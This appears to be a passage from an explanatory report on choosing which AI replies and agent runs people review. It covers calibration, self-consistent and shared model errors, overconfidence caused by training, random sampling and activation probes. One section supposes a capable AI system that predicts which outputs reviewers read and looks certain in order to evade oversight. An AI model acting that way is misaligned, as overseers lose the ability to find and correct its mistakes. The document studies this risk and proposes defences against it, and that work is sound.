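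The guarantee covers accepted verdicts as a group, for pairs like those in the calibration set. In this example, it allows disagreements in about 530 of about 5,300 accepted verdicts, and these could be concentrated in one topic. It does not cover pairs from a new version of the system, so the developer would need new calibration labels after an update. Between updates, people could check a further random sample of accepted verdicts to see whether agreement is falling.

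### Checking an agent's steps or its whole run

An agent, such as a model that searches for documents and carries out tasks on a website, produces a sequence of actions rather than the single reply or comparison considered so far. A developer can have people check individual steps or decide whether the whole run succeeded. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) show in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that confidence in the steps can't simply be converted into confidence in the run.

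They give an example of a two-step task in which each step succeeds half the time. An agent that states 50% confidence at each step is perfectly calibrated, and multiplying these gives a 25% chance that the run will succeed. But if both steps need the same coin to land heads, the true chance is 50%, and if one needs heads and the other tails, it is zero. The step confidences are the same in every case, so they can't be used to tell the cases apart.

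The study tested how well agents judge their own runs by having four language models estimate, at every step, their confidence in the current action and the probability that the whole task would succeed. Two models answered 300 questions from HotpotQA by searching for articles, in at most six steps per question. The other two did household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation, in at most 50 steps per task. In the table, the gap is the estimated probability of success minus the actual success rate, so a positive gap means overconfidence. AUROC measures how well each signal separates runs that succeed from runs that fail.

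| Model and task | Average steps | Success rate | Early gap (points) | Late gap (points) | AUROC, stated probability | AUROC, step number only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 3.2 | 66% | −9.6 | +28.6 | 0.591 | 0.562 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 2.7 | 72% | +24.5 | +60.8 | Higher than step number | 0.495 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 33.5 | 51% | −11.7 | +42.0 | 0.533 | 0.755 |
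| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 38.3 | 32% | +30.1 | +83.2 | 0.293 | 0.768 |

All four models were overconfident late in their runs, though the late figure for Gemini comes from only 13 steps. An average over all steps would hide this for the two Qwen models, because they were underconfident early on and the two errors partly cancel.

In the household tasks, the number of steps predicted failure much better than the agent's stated confidence did. Successful runs tended to finish early, so a run that was still going after 40 steps was probably in trouble. Llama's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.293, which means it tended to be higher on runs that failed. A reviewer who checked Llama's least confident runs would probably find fewer failures than in a random sample. On HotpotQA, where nearly all runs were short, the number of steps was of little use for predicting failure, and Gemini's stated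 probability was the better guide. A developer therefore has to test both signals on the agent's own task.

A reviewer who chooses among finished runs also knows how many steps each one took. Lin and colleagues rightly exclude this number from their comparison for live monitoring, because nobody knows it while the agent is still working. For checks after the fact, however, it can be very informative. With Qwen2.5-32B on HotpotQA, 77% of the runs that finished in three steps succeeded, compared with 13% of those that reached the six-step limit. Many of the runs that reached the limit never produced an answer, so those failures can be identified without a reviewer.

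Catching failures in time is harder. ALFWorld includes a planner that calculates how many steps remain, which makes it possible to find the first error, meaning the first step that moved an agent further from its goal. In runs with such an error, it came about a third of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth of the way through for Llama. Both models stated an average confidence of about 85% in the action at that step, so a rule that sends low-confidence steps to people would probably have missed the error. In about 60% of these runs, the agent later got back to where it had been before the error, but only 8% to 10% of them succeeded, because the agent had used up too many steps.

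Repeated sampling is also much less practical for agents. Five samples at each of 33.5 steps take about 168 model calls per run. At the prices assumed earlier, 10,000 runs would cost about $170 with GPT-6 Luna or $3,400 with GPT-6.1 Sol. Those figures assume 500-token inputs, and agents' inputs are usually far longer. Sampling alternative actions is possible, but repeating whole runs may not be, because repeating a run five times could also repeat its side effects, such as sending the same email five times.

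The choice between steps and runs also affects how many independent labels a developer has. If people check ten steps from each of 20 runs, they produce 200 labels, but steps from the same run share its mistakes and outcome. The sample size for estimating how often the agent completes its task is 20. Lin and colleagues therefore treat each run as one unit when they calculate uncertainty. In ALFWorld, where the agents attempted each game several times, they treat all attempts at a game as one unit.

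Labelled runs can correct an agent's stated probabilities, but they don't necessarily improve the choice of runs to check. On HotpotQA, 25 labelled runs were usually enough to make the probabilities better calibrated, and 200 almost always were. The ranking didn't improve, because the correction can create ties between scores but never reorders them. For Llama in ALFWorld, the correction gave every step nearly the same probability. These probabilities were almost perfectly calibrated overall, but a reviewer couldn't use them to tell which runs had failed.

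## Errors that outputs do not show

Choosing replies for review by how uncertain they look makes sense if four things are true:

- The system's answers vary, or its stated confidence drops, on the inputs where it makes mistakes.
- A human label on one of those answers is worth more than a label on a typical answer.
- The model calls that measure the variation cost less than the labels they save.
- Nothing has shaped the outputs to avoid review.

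If all four claims hold, the shop can use an uncertainty score to choose which replies its staff read. Researchers have repeatedly tested the claim that answers vary where the system errs, and found that it tends to be true but has exceptions. The claim that nothing has shaped the outputs is much harder to test, because the shop can see only the outputs.

### Wrong answers at full agreement

When a model repeats one wrong answer, its outputs look just like those for message D, on which every committee member was confident. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all have the same wrong meaning as the model's answer at temperature zero. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. So as models grow, repeated sampling misses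 a larger share of the errors that remain.

On science questions, semantic entropy separated Llama 3.1 8B's inconsistent errors from its correct answers with an AUROC of 0.88, but for self-consistent errors the AUROC was 0.46. The low figure almost follows from the definition, since a self-consistent error has an entropy of about zero and no correct answer can score lower. The number of errors that are self-consistent matters more than this AUROC.

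On hard questions, most of a model's errors can occur where its repeated answers largely agree, so disagreement between answers does not reveal them. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs from a graduate course in which 53 participants collected 50 answers per question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions, at least 80% of gpt-4.1's answers matched in 77% of the results, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. The majority answer was wrong in 52% of all results, so about 71% of gpt-4.1's wrong majority answers had at least 80% agreement. For the smaller gpt-4.1-mini, when prompted to reason step by step, this share was about 39%.

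These numbers probably overstate the problem for a shop, whose customers rarely ask graduate-level science questions. Some GPQA questions also appear to be ambiguous or mislabelled, and the participants didn't record which version of each model they used. Agreement still correlated positively with correctness in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and test, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59.

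Changing the prompt exposes some of these errors. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, gpt-4.1's majority vote chose the same option in every order only 56% of the time, so part of its agreement came from a preference for certain positions. But other errors survive shuffling. In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026), Qwen3.8-Flash-Next chose the same answer under eight orderings on 46% of questions, and 18% of those answers were wrong. Errors can also survive rewording. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) reports that most errors on TruthfulQA, a test built from popular misconceptions, persist across different prompts, while errors on the medical test Med-HALT look much more like guesses.

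The share of repeated errors also varies a lot between models. In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) took three samples per question and looked at questions on which all three were wrong. At least two of the three answers matched on 62% to 67% of these questions for Llama 3.1 8B, but on only 16% to 30% for Dream 7B. All three matched less often.

A short piece of mathematics shows when agreement can be trusted. Let $P(a^*)$ be the probability that the model gives the correct answer and $\beta$ the probability of its most common wrong answer. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) calls the errors diffuse at level $L$ if

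$$\beta \le \frac{1 - P(a^*)}{L}.$$

A wrong answer can then never have a probability above $1/L$, so if the most common answer does, it must be correct. If errors are spread evenly over three wrong options, agreement above one third is enough. If one misconception accounts for all the errors, $L$ is 1 and no level of agreement is enough. On questions where the most common answer was wrong, the median estimate of $L$ was between 1.33 and 1.50, depending on the model, which gives thresholds of 67% to 75%. Half of these questions would need a higher threshold than the median one, and nobody can calculate $L$ for a new question without knowing the answer.

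Reasoning before answering seems to lower $L$. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared each of two Qwen3 models with its reasoning mode on and off, which kept the weights the same, and measured the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem match. On a set of 500 maths problems, reasoning raised this probability from 0.38 to 0.51 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.30 to 0.49 for the 32-billion one, and it rose in all ten comparisons. The share of problems that the models got wrong at least about half the time also fell, from an average of 37% to 14%. A reasoning model therefore makes fewer errors, but five samples reveal less about those that remain.

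### Mistakes that different models share

Comparing a model's answers with those of another vendor's model reveals a repeated error only if the second model doesn't make the same one. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often pairs of models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice among the wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Pairs of accurate models chose the same wrong option more often than pairs of weak ones, even when the models came from different companies.

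This also affects automatic judges. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, and the grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct. A judge from another vendor would therefore tend to underestimate the shop's failure rate until staff corrected its estimate with their own labels.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even higher rate, with models that got a question wrong choosing the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best single model on 90.5%. Selection is less demanding than voting, though, because it needs only some disagreement. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, so another model disagreed with the best model on at least 83% of its errors. A selector that flagged every disagreement would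 catch these errors, but with 15 models it would probably flag a large part of the pool.

The results for open questions are more encouraging. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Multiple-choice questions leave few ways to be wrong, so some of the matching in the other studies comes from the format. But the two models Tan and colleagues compared are old, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest that more accurate models will share more mistakes.

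Some answers counted as shared errors are correct. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined six problems on which every model in a panel agreed on an answer marked wrong. Two of these answers were correct but written in a different form from the reference answer. On a third problem, the models gave an energy per mole where the reference answer gave the same quantity per gram. On another, all the models made the same faulty assumption about how to count revolutions.

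### How training makes wrong answers look certain

Suppose 70% of people would call a certain message a complaint and 30% would call it a question. Supervised training on their labels has the lowest loss when the model gives "complaint" a probability of 0.7. Reinforcement learning gives a reward for each answer that matches the label. If the model answers "complaint" with probability $q$, its expected reward is

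$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q,$$

which is highest at $q = 1$. The model earns the most by always giving the same answer, although it will be wrong 30% of the time.

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) give this kind of explanation for overconfidence after reinforcement learning. They give a related one for DPO, which widens the gap between preferred and rejected answers without matching how often each occurs. They tested this on Qwen3-4B, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning. Further supervised training cut the model's calibration error from 16.3 to 3.4 percentage points and raised its AUROC from 0.81 to 0.88. Further reinforcement learning or DPO made its confidence less reliable.

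That experiment used token probabilities, but the effect also appears in sampled text. In a single-author preprint, *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) asked Qwen3-14B each question ten times. All ten answers meant the same thing for 1.0% of questions before the model's instruction and preference training and for 28.5% afterwards. Such agreement does no harm when the answer is correct. The size of the effect depends heavily on the training recipe, since the rate after training was 5.5% for a Llama model and 1.0% for a Mistral model. It also depends on how answers are compared. In another of Liu's tests, the rate was 40% using wording and 79% using embeddings.

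Wang and Zhang, whose benchmark favoured using a model's stated confidence, warn that it may reflect a learned style of communication rather than what the model knows. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a narrow test of judging an author's age, stated confidence either gave no information about correctness or tended to be higher for wrong answers in five of six frontier models. Models are also more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user, according to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026). A developer could therefore paste a reply into a new conversation, attribute it to someone else, and ask how likely it is to be right.

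Reinforcement learning doesn't have to make a model overconfident. A Brier reward penalises the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, so a model that is right 70% of the time does best by stating 70%. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), small models trained with Brier-based rewards were well calibrated, while those rewarded only for correct answers were the most overconfident. But a customer of a closed model can't choose the rewards used to train it.

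### What the extra labels and calls are worth

Staff who read varied replies will usually find more failures per label, but those failures may do less damage. Suppose 1,000 customers ask the same question in a month. If the answers vary and 20% are wrong, 200 customers get a wrong answer. If the system repeats one wrong answer, all 1,000 customers get it. A single label could then be enough to find the mistake and correct it in the prompt. A selection method that counts all failed replies equally does not account for this difference.

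Whether model calls cost less than the labels they save depends mainly on the price of a label, as the earlier cost comparison showed. But more calls can't expose an error if the model's answers don't vary. If a model gives the same wrong answer 99% of the time, twenty independent samples will all match 82% of the time.

### When outputs decide what people review

Suppose a shop's staff read half of the system's replies that sound unsure and 2% of those that sound confident, and the shop uses the mistakes they find to train the next version. A wrong reply that sounds unsure is then 25 times as likely to be found and penalized in training as one that sounds confident. Training can therefore teach the system to sound confident when it is wrong, even if nobody intended this and the system has no goal of avoiding review.

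The same pressure can arise without any training. A manager who compares two prompts by how many replies the flag sends to staff will tend to choose the prompt with fewer, whether it prevents mistakes or only hides the signs of them. The flag worked on past replies because nobody was selecting for replies that avoided it. Once people use the flag to judge the system, its past accuracy is a poor guide to its future accuracy.

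A more capable system might also avoid review strategically. If it had an aim that reviewers would oppose and could predict which outputs they would read, it could look certain in the cases that mattered. Every score in the preceding sections is calculated from outputs, so if harmful and harmless outputs look the same, no formula can separate them. The studies of repeated errors used ordinary questions and don't show that strategic avoidance happens, and Tan and colleagues say that the causes of self-consistent errors still need investigation. How likely such behaviour is in a given system is disputed, but selecting examples from outputs alone means assuming that it doesn't happen.

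### The price of a random share

The main protection is to choose a fixed share of the reviewed outputs at random. The system's confidence, whatever its cause, then has no effect on whether people read those outputs. The draw should take place after the system has written its reply, so that the reply can't depend on the result of the draw.

If a failure occurs in a share $p$ of outputs, the chance that $n$ random labels include at least one is $1 - (1-p)^n$. Setting this to 95% gives

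$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

The table uses the two label prices from earlier, the 8.3 cents that Hakimi and colleagues calculated and $5 for a lawyer.

| Failure rate | Random labels needed | Cost at 8.3 cents per label | Cost at $5 per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | $5 | $295 |
| 1% | 299 | $25 | $1,495 |
| 0.5% | 598 | $50 | $2,990 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $249 | $14,975 |

Reviewers need to label 598 outputs for a 95% chance of finding at least one failure that occurs in 0.5% of outputs. On average, those outputs will include three such failures, which may be too few to show what causes them. If reviewers find none, the shop can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.5%. This assumes that reviewers recognise every failure they see. If they miss half, they need 1,197 labels.

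Dividing the sample by topic may not help much when nobody knows which topic contains the failures. Suppose all the failures are in one of 20 equally common topics, where the failure rate is 10%. Finding a failure takes 29 labels in that topic. A team that doesn't know which topic it is has to label 29 replies in each, or 580 altogether.

With 200 labels a week, the shop could use 40 for random replies and 160 for flagged ones. In the earlier example, its staff would find about 33 failures a week instead of 40. At 40 random labels a week, the shop would need 15 weeks to reach 598, and the vendor may replace the model before then. The shop could instead use all its labels on random replies for the first three weeks after each update, then return to the 40/160 split.

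### Independent checkers and known test cases

A checker is more likely to catch a shared mistake if it uses evidence that the model didn't have. If a reply says that a parcel will arrive on Tuesday, one program can compare the date with the courier's records, and another can recalculate a refund from the order. These checks don't rely on a language model's training data, but they cover only claims that a record can settle. People still have to judge whether a reply was rude or misleading.

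The shop can estimate how many errors the selector misses by writing messages whose correct answers it already knows, sending them through the system, and counting how many of the wrong replies its uncertainty score flags. If the score flags 70 of 100 wrong replies, the miss rate is 30%, with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. The shop can also put replies it knows are bad in the review queue to see how often staff overlook them.

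Test cases can be reused, so they cost less than fresh labels, but they show only how the selector handles the kinds of error that somebody thought to include. They can also mislead if the system behaves differently on messages that look like tests. Random review avoids both problems because it uses real messages.

### What internal access would add

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors need more than outputs. With access to weights, activations and gradients, auditors can attack a model more effectively, study how it works and fine-tune it to see what else it can do. Information about the model's training and use also helps them decide what to test. The paper is mainly about finding out what a system could do, whereas the shop wants to know which of its existing replies are wrong.

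A developer can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether the model's answer is wrong. Tan and colleagues compared probes with other signals. The table shows AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions.

| Signal | Access needed | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Outputs or scores, depending on the version | 0.46 | 0.88 |
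| Token probabilities | Scores | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Probability of "True" when the model checks its answer | Scores | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Probe trained on trivia questions | Internal | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Probe trained on science questions | Internal | 0.79 | 0.92 |

Access to the model's internals helped most with the errors that semantic entropy missed. But the probes were clearly worse at detecting self-consistent errors than inconsistent ones, and worse still when their training questions came from another subject.

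The probe's training target also matters. Liu describes semantic entropy probes, which estimate semantic entropy from activations in a single pass, without repeated sampling. But a probe that predicted semantic entropy perfectly would still give self-consistent errors a score of zero. To learn about those errors, a probe needs examples of right and wrong answers.

Other internal signals can be useless or misleading. In Darshan and colleagues' tests, the average confidence inside LLaDA, a model that fills in its answer over many steps, was about 0.95 for both right and wrong answers. A classifier that used when and how the model settled on each word did better, with AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.79 on repeated errors across LLaDA and Dream. Althoubi, who had access to scores, found that a high answer probability predicted a right answer from Qwen3-8B when its reasoning mode was off and a wrong one when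 it was on. In Osman and colleagues' experiments, activations were a weak guide to which examples would be useful in a prompt. If a developer trained a model to satisfy a probe, the training would put the same pressure on its activations as on its outputs.

The activations can come from a model other than the one that wrote the answer. Tan and colleagues also ran Qwen2.5-7B's answers through other models and trained probes on those models' activations. On self-consistent errors, a probe on Qwen's own activations had an AUROC of 0.825. A probe on Llama 3.2 3B, a smaller model, reached 0.813, and one on Llama 3.1 70B reached 0.874. Combining the 70B probe with Qwen's own raised this only to 0.879.

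A developer who can see only a closed model's outputs could therefore get much of the benefit by running an open model over its answers. The probe would need labelled examples of confident mistakes, which selection by uncertainty tends to leave out. If 0.5% of answers were confident mistakes, labelling 598 at random would find only about three. Most of the examples would therefore have to come from questions with known answers, as they did in Tan and colleagues' experiments.
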